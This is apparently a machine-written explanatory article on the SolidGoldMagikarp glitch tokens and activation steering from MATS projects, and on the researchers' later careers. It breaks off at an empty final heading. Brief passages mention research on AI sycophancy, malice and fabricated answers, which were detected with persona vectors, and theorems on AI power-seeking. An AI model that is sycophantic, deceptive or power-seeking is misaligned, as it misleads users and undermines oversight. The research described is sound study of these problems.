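# SolidGoldMagikarp and activation steering: two early MATS successes and the careers that followed

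## What is MATS, and how did two of its fellows find the SolidGoldMagikarp tokens?

MATS is a training programme for people who want to do research in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what their makers and users intend. It pairs newcomers, now called fellows, with established researchers, called mentors, for a research project. In 2023 the programme called the newcomers scholars and went by the name SERI MATS, after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which ran it with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, according to the call for applications *SERI MATS Summer 2023 Cohort*.

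In early 2023, two projects linked to MATS drew far more attention than beginners' work usually gets. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found words that made OpenAI's GPT models behave strangely, the best known being "SolidGoldMagikarp". A team around Alex Turner, a MATS mentor, changed what a language model wrote by adding vectors to its internal activity.

For the winter of 2022–23, MATS announced 17 mentors and had applicants answer questions specific to the mentor they wanted. Fellows attended seminars and workshops alongside their research. That winter MATS also introduced Scholar Support staff, who gave one-to-one help with planning and getting unstuck. *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*, the programme's account of its selection and teaching, says one reason for these staff was to separate support from evaluation, so that fellows could raise problems they would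 not take to a mentor. Rumbelow and Watkins did their work in about two months, in a London office.

Their discovery depends on how a language model processes text. A program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Its developers build the vocabulary, the set of possible tokens, from a large sample of text. They start with single bytes, merge the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token, and repeat until the vocabulary reaches the size they want. GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, many of which include a leading space. The model looks up each token's embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that represents the token and has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2. These vectors pass through a stack of layers that each alter them, and the vectors computed along the way are called activations. The model uses the final activations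 to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Embeddings start as random numbers and are adjusted during training, so a token that never appears in the training text never gets a meaningful embedding.

### The search that led to the tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins set out to build a method for finding the prompt that most strongly pushes a model towards a chosen output, and were not looking for strange words. They present the method in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023), whose title mentions it only in brackets.

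Rumbelow and Watkins took the idea from feature visualisation, a technique for studying image classifiers. A researcher starts with a random image and gradually changes its pixels to raise the classifier's score for a label such as "goldfish". The resulting picture shows the features the classifier associates with goldfish. If it shows only water, the classifier has learned to detect the places where goldfish live, and its makers need more training pictures. Rumbelow and Watkins wanted to do the same for text, but tokens are discrete and can't be changed gradually like pixels. So they adjusted embeddings, which vary continuously, and added constraints that kept each vector close to that of a real token.

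This works only if related tokens have embeddings near one another. The pair ran k-means clustering over the whole vocabulary and found that related tokens do lie close together. The procedure places a set number of centres, assigns every token to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its tokens, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Many of the groups made sense, and different random starting points produced much the same groups.

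Rumbelow and Watkins looked up the token nearest each group's centre, expecting a typical member that would show what the group was about. Over many runs, they kept finding the same few strings, including " TheNitromeFan", " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint", which were unrelated to the groups and rarely belonged to them.

Their first explanation, that these tokens had the smallest norm (their vectors lay closest to the zero point of the space), was wrong. Their second was that the tokens lay closest to the centroid, or average position, of all 50,257 tokens. This held in GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's vocabulary, where " SolidGoldMagikarp" was the fifth-closest token to the centroid, at a distance of 0.063, while the average token was 1.003 away.

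A token near the centroid of all the tokens can be closer to a group's centre than the group's typical member is. Suppose every ordinary token is at distance 1 from the overall centroid, and a group of them has its centre at distance 0.5. The group's members are then about √(1 − 0.25), or 0.87, from that centre, while a token at the overall centroid is only 0.5 away. The same is true for other groups like this one, so the same token keeps turning up near their centres.

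In their follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) confirmed the pattern in GPT2-small but found the reverse in GPT2-xl, the largest GPT-2, where the odd tokens tended to lie as far from the centroid as possible. They suggested that the embeddings of these tokens had hardly moved from their random starting values, and that those values differed between models. Closeness to the centroid was therefore a good way to find the tokens in some models, but it could not be what made them odd.

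### Asking the models

The pair searched the web for the strings, learned little, and then asked ChatGPT about them. It treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute". When they asked it to repeat " TheNitromeFan", it answered "182".

ChatGPT was poorly suited to further tests because it was changing daily and gave users no control over its settings. Rumbelow and Watkins switched to davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and set its temperature to 0. At that setting a model always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time. They wrote twelve variants of a request to repeat a string and put the odd tokens into each.

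The model seldom repeated the string it was given. For "StreamerBot" it produced "You're a jerk." For " guiActiveUn" it produced "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often, even at temperature 0. For one prompt with " petertodd", it spelled out in hyphenated capitals a complaint that the world is mad and nothing in it is fair. Other completions included claims not to have heard the request, or a different odd token in place of the one in the prompt.

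To count such tokens, the pair ran the whole vocabulary through requests of this kind. Automatic matching removed every token that davinci-instruct-beta could repeat, which left a few thousand. They then asked ChatGPT to copy these out in lists of 50, which cut the number to 374. They judged 133 of these "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". The confused ones were mostly fragments that rarely stand alone, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT completed to "website". The pair admit that the boundary was a matter of judgement, and the weird list soon grew to 141.

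The famous completions need some discounting, because they are the most striking of many thousands and nearly all came from davinci-instruct-beta. A reader who tried to reproduce the results got the substituted words and the answers that broke off early, but no insults or menacing replies. GPT-2 and GPT-J gave blander evasive answers. The finding that the models struggle to repeat the tokens is better supported. Rumbelow and Watkins tested 85 of these strange tokens against ordinary English words and random strings of letters and digits. Since GPT-2 and GPT-J had not been trained to follow instructions, they were given three worked examples of repetition before each request. All three models did noticeably worse on the strange tokens, though the difference was smallest for GPT2-xl.

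An example from the discussion under the follow-up post shows that the token causes the fault, not the letters. When a user put the string rawdownload inside quotation marks, ChatGPT returned "LL", but it copied the string correctly without them. A quotation mark directly before the word makes the tokenizer use the single token "rawdownload", while a space makes it split the word into " raw" and "download", both of which the model had seen often.

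### Why the tokens misfire

Rumbelow and Watkins offered what they called a partial explanation, and it has become the accepted one. The vocabulary came from scraped web text that included shop software, game logs and Reddit threads, but the models were trained on more carefully selected text. A string common in the first collection could get its own token but rarely appear in the second. Others, including the MATS mentor Stuart Armstrong, had the same idea at about the same time.

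Commenters worked out where some of the tokens came from. One found a list on the code-hosting site GitHub that contained " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", " Smartstocks" and several more of the strings. Another recognised it as the leaderboard of r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together, one number per comment. The most devoted members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times, which is plenty for a tokenizer to treat a username as a common word, and comments containing only a number are an obvious thing to filter out of training text. The counting may also explain the "182", since a commenter noticed that ChatGPT sometimes treated these usernames as numbers. Readers traced other tokens to modifications for the game Kerbal Space Program and to the mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. The creator of TPPStreamerBot explained in the comments that the program had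 relayed messages to Reddit from a mass-played game of Pokémon.

The GPT-J measurements fit this account well. The 28 tokens nearest the centroid are all between 0.061 and 0.065 away from it, and they include both usernames and meaningless stray bytes. We would expect such a narrow spread if training had not changed these tokens' vectors.

One of two objections in the comments came from a reader who passed on a colleague's view that the whole thing was a case of "hubness", a known effect in which a few points in a high-dimensional space are among the nearest neighbours of a great many others. Music retrieval researchers had found that their system kept returning a Joni Mitchell song for the same reason. Rumbelow and Watkins accepted the term, having noticed that the odd tokens seemed closer to everything than any other tokens were. But hubness explains only why the strings kept appearing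 in the search, not why a model cannot repeat them. The failures also occurred in GPT2-xl, where the tokens lay at the far edge of the space.

The other objection was that the clustering was an artefact of GPT-2's design and would not carry over to GPT-3. A model uses vectors both to read tokens and to score them as possible next tokens. Let *h* be the model's final vector and *w* the scoring vector of some token. The token's score is the product *w·h*, and each training step shifts *w* in proportion to −(*p* − *y*)*h*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the token and *y* is 1 if the token came next and 0 otherwise. For a token that never comes next, *y* is always 0, so every step pushes *w* away from *h*. All unused tokens get much the same push and end up together. GPT-2 is "tied", meaning it uses the same vectors for reading and scoring, so this drift also moves the embeddings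 used for reading. The commenter understood GPT-3 to be untied. Testing his explanation would require an untied model with the GPT-2 vocabulary, and he knew of none.

Another commenter pointed to GPT-J. Rumbelow and Watkins had already found the cluster there, so tying cannot be its only cause. The objection still partly applies to GPT-2, where the drift probably accounts for some of the pattern. Nobody outside OpenAI could check GPT-3, because the company had not published the model's embeddings.

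The pair guessed that the answers varied at temperature 0 because a model with no clear basis for choosing a continuation gives several almost equal scores, so tiny rounding errors decide between them. A commenter pointed out that the probabilities from OpenAI's models also varied by around 1% on ordinary prompts. That variation usually goes unnoticed because one continuation scores clearly higher than the others.

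### Reception, and who was first

The post appeared in early February 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research is published and debated. The magazine Vice reported on it. Futurism's *Forbidden Phrases* summarised the Vice article and repeated the test, getting "disperse" where the researchers had got "distribute". By 9 February, Scott Alexander's widely read newsletter, Astral Codex Ten, had included the finding in a links post. A blogger at New Savanna found it there and wrote *ChatGPT goes wild! Is “SolidGoldMagikarp” the new “42”?* (2023).

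Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and one of the first people to work on alignment, wrote that he strongly approved, though he had not checked the work closely. He liked the pair's approach of using technical tools to find something odd inside a model and then looking for odd behaviour to match. "People who produce interesting new kinds of AI breakages should be cherished", he wrote. One commenter thought the post was great but was confused that it had become the tenth-highest-scoring in the forum's history, even after adjusting for inflation in the scores. Another pointed to a 2019 paper on "universal adversarial triggers", which had already described a way of crafting prompts that force a chosen output, but the attention went to the tokens, a by-product of the pair's research.

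By 14 February OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT. The older GPT-3 models that it offered to developers went on misbehaving.

A Twitter thread dated 2 February, a few days before the post, names SolidGoldMagikarp as a favourite token, credits a different user for it, and invites readers to try making GPT-3 repeat it. The thread is weak evidence of an independent discovery. One message in it describes using such tokens to work out which instruction-following model came from which base model, the experiment that the pseudonymous researcher janus wrote up a week later in *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* (2023). That write-up credits the discovery of the tokens to Rumbelow and Watkins. Someone else may well have noticed the string in the vocabulary as a curiosity, but nothing in the thread shows that anyone had independently found the cluster or the behaviour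 that went with it.

Another LessWrong writer had already published an exploration of GPT-2's embeddings that touched on some of these rare tokens, but he had not checked what a model did when given one.

### Glitch tokens since 2023

The write-up by janus put the tokens to their first practical use, which was to identify the base model that another model was trained from. If an untrained embedding keeps its random starting value, a model and its descendants should make the same errors on that token, while unrelated models should make different ones. When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", the base model code-davinci-002 gave a probability of 32% to a word beginning "dis" and 33% to one beginning "dist", as in "disperse" and "distribute". Two models trained from it each gave one of these options more than 99%. The unrelated base model davinci gave both options less than 0.1%. The method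 failed for two of the instruction-following models, which matched none of the base models tested.

OpenAI's patch dealt with only one product and left the cause in place. By April 2023, LessWrong users were listing anomalous tokens for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Two months later Willison (2023), in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, noted that GPT-4 read that string as "jndl" or "JDL". The string probably comes from the username of r/counting's top contributor, who had made 163,477 posts there. By then people were using the name "glitch tokens" for tokens in a model's vocabulary that were rare or absent in its training text.

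Rumbelow and Watkins had needed several rounds of prompting and a lot of judging by eye to find glitch tokens, but the search soon became routine engineering. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024), by two researchers at the AI company Cohere, noted that glitch tokens had turned up in many models but that there was no reliable way to detect them. It introduced an automatic method that picks out suspicious tokens from the tokenizer and the model's weights, then confirms them by prompting. AnomaLLMy, a technique from the same year, does not need the weights and flags tokens after which a model is unusually unsure what comes next.

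Any developer who builds a vocabulary from one body of text and trains on another can produce new glitch tokens. In January 2025 a LessWrong post catalogued some in DeepSeek-V3 and r1, two Chinese models. A reviewer who looked back at the original SolidGoldMagikarp post for LessWrong's review of 2023 thought the phenomenon mostly or entirely gone from current models, which may be right for that particular token. The mismatch can also serve as evidence about training data, since an embedding that training barely changed points to something the training text lacked. In September 2025 the post *What GPT-oss Leaks About OpenAI's Training Data* examined the open-weight gpt-oss models in this way.

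## What did Turner's team add to activation steering, and how has the method held up?

Activation steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs, without retraining it. Turner's team first tried it on a small neural network that moves a mouse through a maze. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network by rewarding it whenever the mouse reached a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares in the top-right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

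### The maze experiments

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverge at some square. Mini and Grietzer had MATS support, and Turner supervised. A simple statistical model using only three distances predicted the mouse's choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The network seemed to have at least two goals, with the layout of the maze determining which one it pursued.

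To make a "cheese vector", the team ran the network on two pictures of the same maze, one with the cheese and one without. They recorded the 32,768 activations about halfway through the network and subtracted the second set from the first. They then subtracted this vector from the network's activations at every step the mouse took. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding random numbers of a similar size made the mouse wander incoherently, so the effect did not come just from disturbing the network.

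It is less clear what the vector removed. Adding it did almost nothing, though it should have drawn the mouse more strongly to the cheese if it represented a desire for cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was in roughly the same place. Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector removes the information that there is cheese at that location, and that adding it repeats information the network already has. This explanation fits the results better, and it makes the experiment weaker evidence that one can edit a network's goals.

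The cheese vector also helped the team find where the network represents the cheese's location. Of the 128 channels at that layer, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations, eleven visibly followed the cheese around the maze. When the team set a single activation in one of these channels to +5.5, the mouse often headed for the matching place in the maze. Moving the real cheese steered the mouse better than any of these edits, so the network must have represented the cheese's location in other ways too.

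A member of the team doubted that the trick was general, since they had only one working vector. Turner gave himself a day to find another. He took the difference in activations between a maze and a copy in which he had opened a path further up into the top-right corner. He had given this first idea a 30% chance of working. Adding the "top-right vector" drew the mouse to the corner, and it often worked in other mazes too. It could also be combined with the cheese vector, with each having roughly its usual effect. Subtracting it did not keep the mouse away from the corner, and Turner could not say why.

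He conjectured that the same arithmetic would work on language models. One could subtract the activations for a not-nice prompt from those for a nice one, then add the resulting "niceness vector" to later runs. He initially put the chance that such edits could quickly change a language model's tendencies at 60%, lowered it to 35% on 4 March 2023 after other maze vectors had failed, and raised it to 65% five days later.

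### Activation addition

In May 2023 the team published its results on GPT2-xl, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Activation addition, or ActAdd, as they came to call the method, has four steps:

1. Choose two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one if their lengths differ.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations just before a chosen layer. Call them h₊ and h₋.
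3. Subtract h₋ from h₊ and multiply the difference by a coefficient c. The result is the steering vector.
4. Run the model on a new prompt, add the steering vector to its activations h just before the same layer, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

The new activations are therefore

h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

The method adds activations token by token from the start of the text. In GPT2-xl each token's vector has 1,600 entries, but the team explained the arithmetic with a toy version in which each vector is a single number and there is no second prompt to subtract. The prompt " wedding" has two tokens, a marker that opens every text and the word itself. Suppose their activations before layer 6 are −10 and 36, and the new prompt is "I love dogs", where "I" has an activation of 20. With a coefficient of 1, the opening marker's activation falls by 10 and that of "I" rises to 56. With a coefficient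 of 2, the changes are −20 and +72. The activations of "love" and "dogs" don't change at this point, but later layers carry information forward from earlier tokens, so the addition affects the words the model writes next.

The team's best-known example used the prompts "Love" and "Hate", layer 6 and a coefficient of 5. Both prompts begin with the same marker, so its activations cancel and steering changes only the activations of the tokens after it. Given "I hate you because", the ordinary model continued with an insult, while the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

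The team advised subtracting a second prompt because this seemed to do less harm to the model's general abilities, but there was little evidence for this. One commenter compared outputs steered with "Love" alone and with "Love" minus "Hate", without knowing which was which. He or she found "Love" alone more loving 15 times and "Love" minus "Hate" 12 times, with no difference in coherence. Turner replied that the advice came from early tests with other prompts and that he had no experiment to cite.

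### The evidence on GPT-2

Striking completions are easy to select, and the team said it had shown the best of three for each example. It therefore also measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text, on GPT-4's summaries of trends in the wedding and shipping industries. Adding a "weddings" vector before any of layers 10 to 17 lowered perplexity on the wedding sentences and left it unchanged on the shipping sentences. Adding it before layer 9 or an earlier layer raised perplexity on the shipping sentences, which suggests that the vector made wedding words more likely regardless of topic.

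To test whether the vector merely acts like an extra word in the prompt, the team compared adding it with putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence. The vector multiplied perplexity by 0.875 on wedding sentences and 0.994 on the others, while the extra word multiplied it by 0.890 and 1.132. The word helped about as much on wedding sentences but raised perplexity on the others, so the two operations are different. The comparison doesn't show that steering beats prompting, because, as the team pointed out, nobody who wanted a model to discuss weddings would prompt it that way. A better prompt would ask the model to discuss them.

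A second check used "Anger" minus "Calm". Adding the activations recorded at layer 20 made the model noticeably angrier, but adding the words' scaled-up embeddings before layer 20 did not. The earlier layers must therefore have contributed something the embeddings lacked.

Other attempts failed. The team spent about an hour trying to find a vector that made the model write in French, without success. A commenter later produced French-looking text with the smallest GPT-2 by adding together 56 differences, but the text made little sense, and that model could hardly write French to begin with. A vector meant to make the model follow the word "goose" with a special phrase produced gibberish. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked, but " anger" minus "calm" had little effect, although the two vectors were similar in size.

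The vector's strength also mattered. At layer 16, coefficients above 3 began to damage the model's predictions on unrelated text. Several published examples used coefficients of 5, 10 or 15 at other layers, and the team accepted that some of these had probably harmed the model. The finding that steering left other abilities intact therefore applied only to well-chosen settings, which someone had to search for each time.

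### What was new

Nishant Subramani and colleagues had steered a language model with vectors in 2022, before Turner's team did, using the smallest GPT-2. They chose a sentence, then optimized a random vector until adding it made the model produce that sentence. They could also change the sentiment of a text by adding and subtracting such vectors. Turner's team took its vectors directly from the activations for ordinary prompts, so a person could try a new idea in minutes without a training set or optimization code.

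This way of making vectors also had precedents outside language models. In 2016 Tom White made a "smile vector" for an image generator by subtracting the average vector of unsmiling faces from that of smiling ones. Researchers had known since 2013 that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen" in word embeddings. The surprise in 2023 was that such crude sums worked in the middle of a large language model, which nobody had trained to handle them.

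Several groups were working on similar methods that year. Evan Hernandez and colleagues edited facts in GPT-J with vectors found by optimization. In June, Kenneth Li and colleagues published *Inference-Time Intervention*, a method that shifts activations to get more truthful answers. Andy Zou and colleagues grouped related techniques under the name "representation engineering". With so many people close to the same idea, someone would probably have developed simple steering vectors soon even without Turner's team.

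### From a blog post to benchmark claims

The team changed its claims as it turned the post into a paper. It first dropped the original name, "algebraic value editing", because the name assumed that the team was editing a model's values. A preprint followed in August 2023, with tests on a large body of web text and a set of simple factual questions. At the best layer, the wedding vector got the model to write about weddings more than 90% of the time, up from about 2%, and barely affected its answers to the factual questions.

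The team prepared a more ambitious version for the 2025 ICLR conference. It has a new title and mainly steers a LLaMA-3 model instead of GPT-2, according to the team's page for the paper, *activation addition*. In the abstract, the team claims the best results to date at making text less toxic and turning negative text positive. Some of the figures behind those claims are below, for the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 and the older 6.7-billion-parameter OPT. PREADD-S is a rival method that compares the model's predictions with and without an added prompt.

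| Model and method | Toxicity (lower is better) | Negative text turned positive | Perplexity in the sentiment test (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, unsteered | 0.134 | 44.5% | 9.4 |
| OPT, prompting | 0.200 | 36.5% | 50.9 |
| OPT, PREADD-S | 0.134 | 62.4% | 67.1 |
| OPT, ActAdd | 0.112 | 56.4% | 21.0 |
| LLaMA-3, unsteered | 0.114 | 41.7% | 6.1 |
| LLaMA-3, ActAdd | 0.108 | 66.9% | 15.2 |

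The toxicity result is sound but modest. On OPT, toxicity was 8% lower with ActAdd than with the best competing method, a form of PREADD. On LLaMA-3, which was less toxic to begin with, ActAdd lowered toxicity by 5%.

ActAdd had the highest success rate at shifting sentiment from negative to positive, 66.9%, but that result comes from LLaMA-3, while the rival methods ran on OPT. On OPT, PREADD-S did better than ActAdd, although its text was much less fluent. From positive to negative, ActAdd succeeded 43.2% of the time on OPT. Two rivals beat it, including FUDGE, which reached 53.2% with about the same fluency. ActAdd's text had between one and a half and three times the perplexity of unsteered text.

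Prompting OPT worked worse here than leaving it alone. OPT was trained to continue text, not to follow instructions, so it was a poor test of what a prompt can do. Models in common use follow instructions much better, and later comparisons with prompting had different results.

### Steering since 2023

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2024), Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, including Turner, replaced the single pair of prompts with many. One example in each pair showed a behaviour, such as making up an answer, and the other did not. They averaged the differences in activations across pairs, which removes much of what is peculiar to any one pair. They also added the vector at every token after the user's prompt, whereas ActAdd had usually changed only the first few tokens of the prompt itself. On Llama 2 Chat, a model trained for conversation, they could strengthen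 or weaken a behaviour by changing the coefficient's sign and size.

*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao et al., 2025) found that the gains from using more examples to make a steering vector tail off at around 80. It also found that steering worked reliably only on inputs like those used to make the vector, that hostile inputs could reverse its effect, and that steering raised the model's perplexity overall. Steering degraded larger models less. These results make the early finding that a wedding vector did not affect unrelated text look like a favourable case rather than a typical one.

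A likely reason for the unreliability is that a steering vector pushes the model's activations in the same direction whatever the text. This works if a behaviour corresponds to roughly the same direction in every context, but otherwise a push that helps with one question can do nothing for the next, or make things worse. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) looks for geometric signs of when this will happen. It also explains that people keep using the method because it usually needs less data than finetuning (further training on chosen examples), takes little compute to run and works alongside prompting.

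*AxBench* (2025) compared steering with other ways of getting a model to work a given concept into its answers while still answering the question fluently. Prompting did best, followed by finetuning. Simple steering vectors, made from differences between average activations, were well behind both, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to break activations down into many separate features, each of which can serve as a steering direction, and many researchers had hoped that they would give finer control. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the finding on sparse autoencoders, using AxBench's ratings on a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters and concepts drawn from Stack Exchange forums.

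Turner ran into the same problem after he joined Google DeepMind. He and his colleagues trained steering vectors for Gemini 1.5, this time with optimization, and raised its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by more than 10%. After Google updated the model, prompting became so much more effective that the vectors no longer beat it, and the team ended the project. So prompting is usually the better first choice for getting a capable model to adopt a tone, a topic or a habit. It is often the only choice, since steering requires access to a model's activations, which companies rarely give users.

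Steering has proved more useful to people who build and study models, who may want to change something that a prompt doesn't reliably control. In 2025 researchers working with Anthropic made "persona vectors" for traits such as sycophancy, malice and a tendency to make things up by comparing a model's average activations when it showed the trait and when it did not, much as contrastive activation addition does. The vectors let them detect a model drifting towards a trait and identify training data likely to cause the drift. Steering a model away from the trait after training worked but reduced some of its general ability. They had more success adding the unwanted vector during training and removing it afterwards. Because the vector already supplied the trait, the training data put less pressure on the model to learn it.

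## What did the researchers do afterwards, and how much did the results matter?

Rumbelow started a company, Watkins wrote a book, and Turner and some of his team went on to AI companies and research institutes. Some of this might have happened without the two results. To estimate how much difference each result made, we need to know what each person was doing beforehand and what connects the result to their later work.

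The most direct evidence that a result led to a researcher's later work is the researcher's own account, though people can misjudge this. Claims by MATS and its mentors count for less, because they use the successes of former fellows to attract new fellows. The order of events alone is weak evidence, since people who do well at research tend to find good jobs anyway.

| Person | Before the result | Afterwards | Evidence of a link |
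|---|---|---|---|
| Jessica Rumbelow | Interpretability researcher at St Andrews | Runs Leap Laboratories | Order of events; MATS says it helped create the company |
| Matthew Watkins | Mathematician | Wrote a book about the tokens | The subject of the book |
| Alex Turner | Established alignment researcher and MATS mentor | Google DeepMind, until June 2026 | Order of events; he went on working on steering there |
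| Lisa Thiergart | MATS fellow | MIRI, then the SL5 Task Force | Her own account, which credits the team |

### Rumbelow and Leap Laboratories

Before MATS, Rumbelow was a research scientist at the University of St Andrews, according to MATS's *Jessica Rumbelow*. She applied deep learning to digital pathology (the study of scanned tissue samples) while finishing a PhD on model-agnostic interpretability (methods for explaining the outputs of any kind of model). Her profile on the business directory The Org, *Jessica Rumbelow*, also lists a research post at the company Aligned AI, work for the volunteer programme AI Safety Camp, a degree in fine art, and jobs as a web developer and creative director.

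She had received recognition for her interpretability work before SolidGoldMagikarp. At the Safe and Trustworthy AI Workshop in 2022, she tied for first place with another fellow, Dane Sherburn, for a poster on a method called Hierarchical Perturbation.

She was also thinking about starting a company. While at MATS in 2022, she published an idea for a "guardian AI", a program that would sit between a person and a recommendation system. It might keep quarrels out of a Twitter feed, or let someone watch maths lectures on YouTube without being drawn into other videos. When a reader asked whether it could be built now, Rumbelow said she was considering it for after MATS and added, "I'll need a couple of cofounders." She was evidently still a fellow when she wrote this, and her comments about SolidGoldMagikarp came later. She may already have known about the odd tokens, but she can't have got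 the idea of founding a company from the publicity.

In early 2023 she founded Leap Laboratories, which began with interpretability and has since moved towards scientific discovery. MATS describes it as a venture-backed startup that develops "AI interpretability for knowledge discovery". This work is much closer to her doctoral research than to the guardian idea.

Rumbelow's company trains a neural network on scientific data, then uses its own interpretability algorithms to extract the patterns the network has learned in a form people can read, according to her co-founder's startup contest entry (The AI Conference, *Jugal Patel*). In plant biology, the company reports finding a combination of genes and nutrients that greatly improves a plant's roots. It hopes networks will pick up relationships that no scientist thought to test.

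Rumbelow and Watkins had been attempting something similar when they came across the tokens, as their prompt-generation method was also meant to show what a network had learned. The company continues this part of the SolidGoldMagikarp research, which few readers of the post noticed, and has no use for the glitch tokens.

How well the business is doing is harder to judge. In its contest entry, the company claims that its method is 100 times faster than existing ones, works in any field and is free of bias, and says it found strong evidence against a basic assumption of meteorology. These are a contestant's claims about its own product, and the list of achievements is more modest: two discoveries, 11 collaborations and negotiations over a first pilot project in industry. The company planned to begin with agricultural biology and materials science. Besides Rumbelow and Patel, it had a chief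 technology officer, Robbie McCorkell, and a chief science officer, Zohreh Shams.

Leap Labs' *Scientific Discovery in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* is more careful about the method. It advises researchers to repeat an analysis on different subsets of the data and with different models, and ideally to try it first on artificial data whose causes they know. These checks matter because a network can predict well from a pattern that doesn't cause the outcome. For example, hospital patients with more visitors might recover faster only because the sickest patients are not allowed any.

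MATS has named Leap Laboratories as one of the new alignment organisations it helped to create, along with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. That description fits Leap's beginnings better than its later business. The contest entry does not mention alignment and is aimed at customers who develop crops, drugs and materials. Press coverage of the tokens may have helped Rumbelow get investors to listen, but I am guessing from the timing. She already had the expertise and the wish to start a company, and I expect she would have founded one without SolidGoldMagikarp.

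### Watkins and the book

Watkins's later work depends on the result much more obviously. *Matthew Watkins*, a short biography from his publisher, Hachette, describes him as a British mathematician and AI safety researcher who studied language models at MATS in Berkeley and London. After the first posts, he kept writing about the tokens on LessWrong, particularly " petertodd" and " Leilan", and studied how GPT-J handles spelling. His book, *SolidGoldMagikarp: A Descent Into the AI Underworld*, went on sale on 27 August 2026.

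Watkins's book clearly would not exist without the tokens, but what he would have done instead is unknown. He might have written about something else, stayed in alignment research, or gone back to mathematics.

Watkins and Rumbelow found the tokens together in London while working on something else. On its page advertising the book *SolidGoldMagikarp*, Hachette tells a more dramatic story than the original posts did. In Hachette's version, Watkins goes to San Francisco to study an early version of ChatGPT and uncovers the tokens there. Readers of the first posts had already traced many of the tokens to Reddit usernames and computer games, but Hachette also asks whether they might be a trail left by whistleblowers.

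One endorsement on the same page calls Watkins "the sole witness" to the story, which leaves out both Rumbelow and the readers who triggered the models' strange behavior themselves. The biography quotes Yudkowsky calling the research "one of the more hopeful processes happening on Earth right now", though he was praising Rumbelow and Watkins's joint work. Publishers write such pages to sell books, and Watkins may tell the story differently in the book.

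The page's other endorsement suggests that the book is partly about the people who study AI risk. Erik Davis, whom Weidenfeld & Nicolson's *Matthew Watkins* identifies as the endorsement's writer, praises Watkins's care with the details and his dry view of some parts of the Bay Area alignment scene. A book like this can reach people who will never read a paper on tokenizers, but it can also revive the more mysterious interpretations of the tokens, three years after researchers found an ordinary explanation for them.

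### Turner's path through DeepMind

Turner was already well known in alignment research before the steering result, so it did not launch his career. MATS's *Alex Turner* lists three earlier contributions. He had proved theorems about when an agent pursuing a goal will tend to seek power. He had proposed Attainable Utility Preservation, which discourages side effects by penalising an AI system for changing how well it could achieve other goals. He had also helped formulate shard theory, an account of how human values form that gave Team Shard its name.

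In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner recalls several summers as an intern and then a postdoctoral post at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley research centre that Stuart Russell founded. He mentored the fellows on the steering project.

Turner later became a research scientist at Google DeepMind, where he tried to steer Gemini with the same method. The result may well have helped him get the job. But DeepMind had plenty of other reasons to hire him, and we can't tell how much the result mattered just because the job came after it.

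The steering paper is an unreliable record of where Turner worked. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) lists him as an "Independent researcher" in a version that includes the LLaMA-3 experiments, but his work on Gemini 1.5 places him at DeepMind at about that time. Authors choose which affiliation to give on a paper, and it may not be their employer.

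The result has been most useful to Turner as a mentor. MATS credits his fellows with introducing "the now-staple technique" of steering vectors, and Turner lists the same work first among the research achievements on his page for prospective fellows. Applicants are likely to see this generous account. "Staple" is fair, but "introduced" is too strong, because the paper takes the term "steering vector" from earlier work by Subramani and colleagues.

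Turner left DeepMind on 9 June 2026. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he writes that he resigned because Google had agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon without binding restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He says he had sent Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight, and had organised a petition, signed by about 250 colleagues, asking Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to stop any such deal. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) gives the same reason for his resignation.

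When he wrote about leaving, Turner was unemployed and described himself as an independent alignment researcher. He had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. That suggests he could have found another job quickly, but by then his reputation was based on much more than one result from 2023.

### The rest of the team

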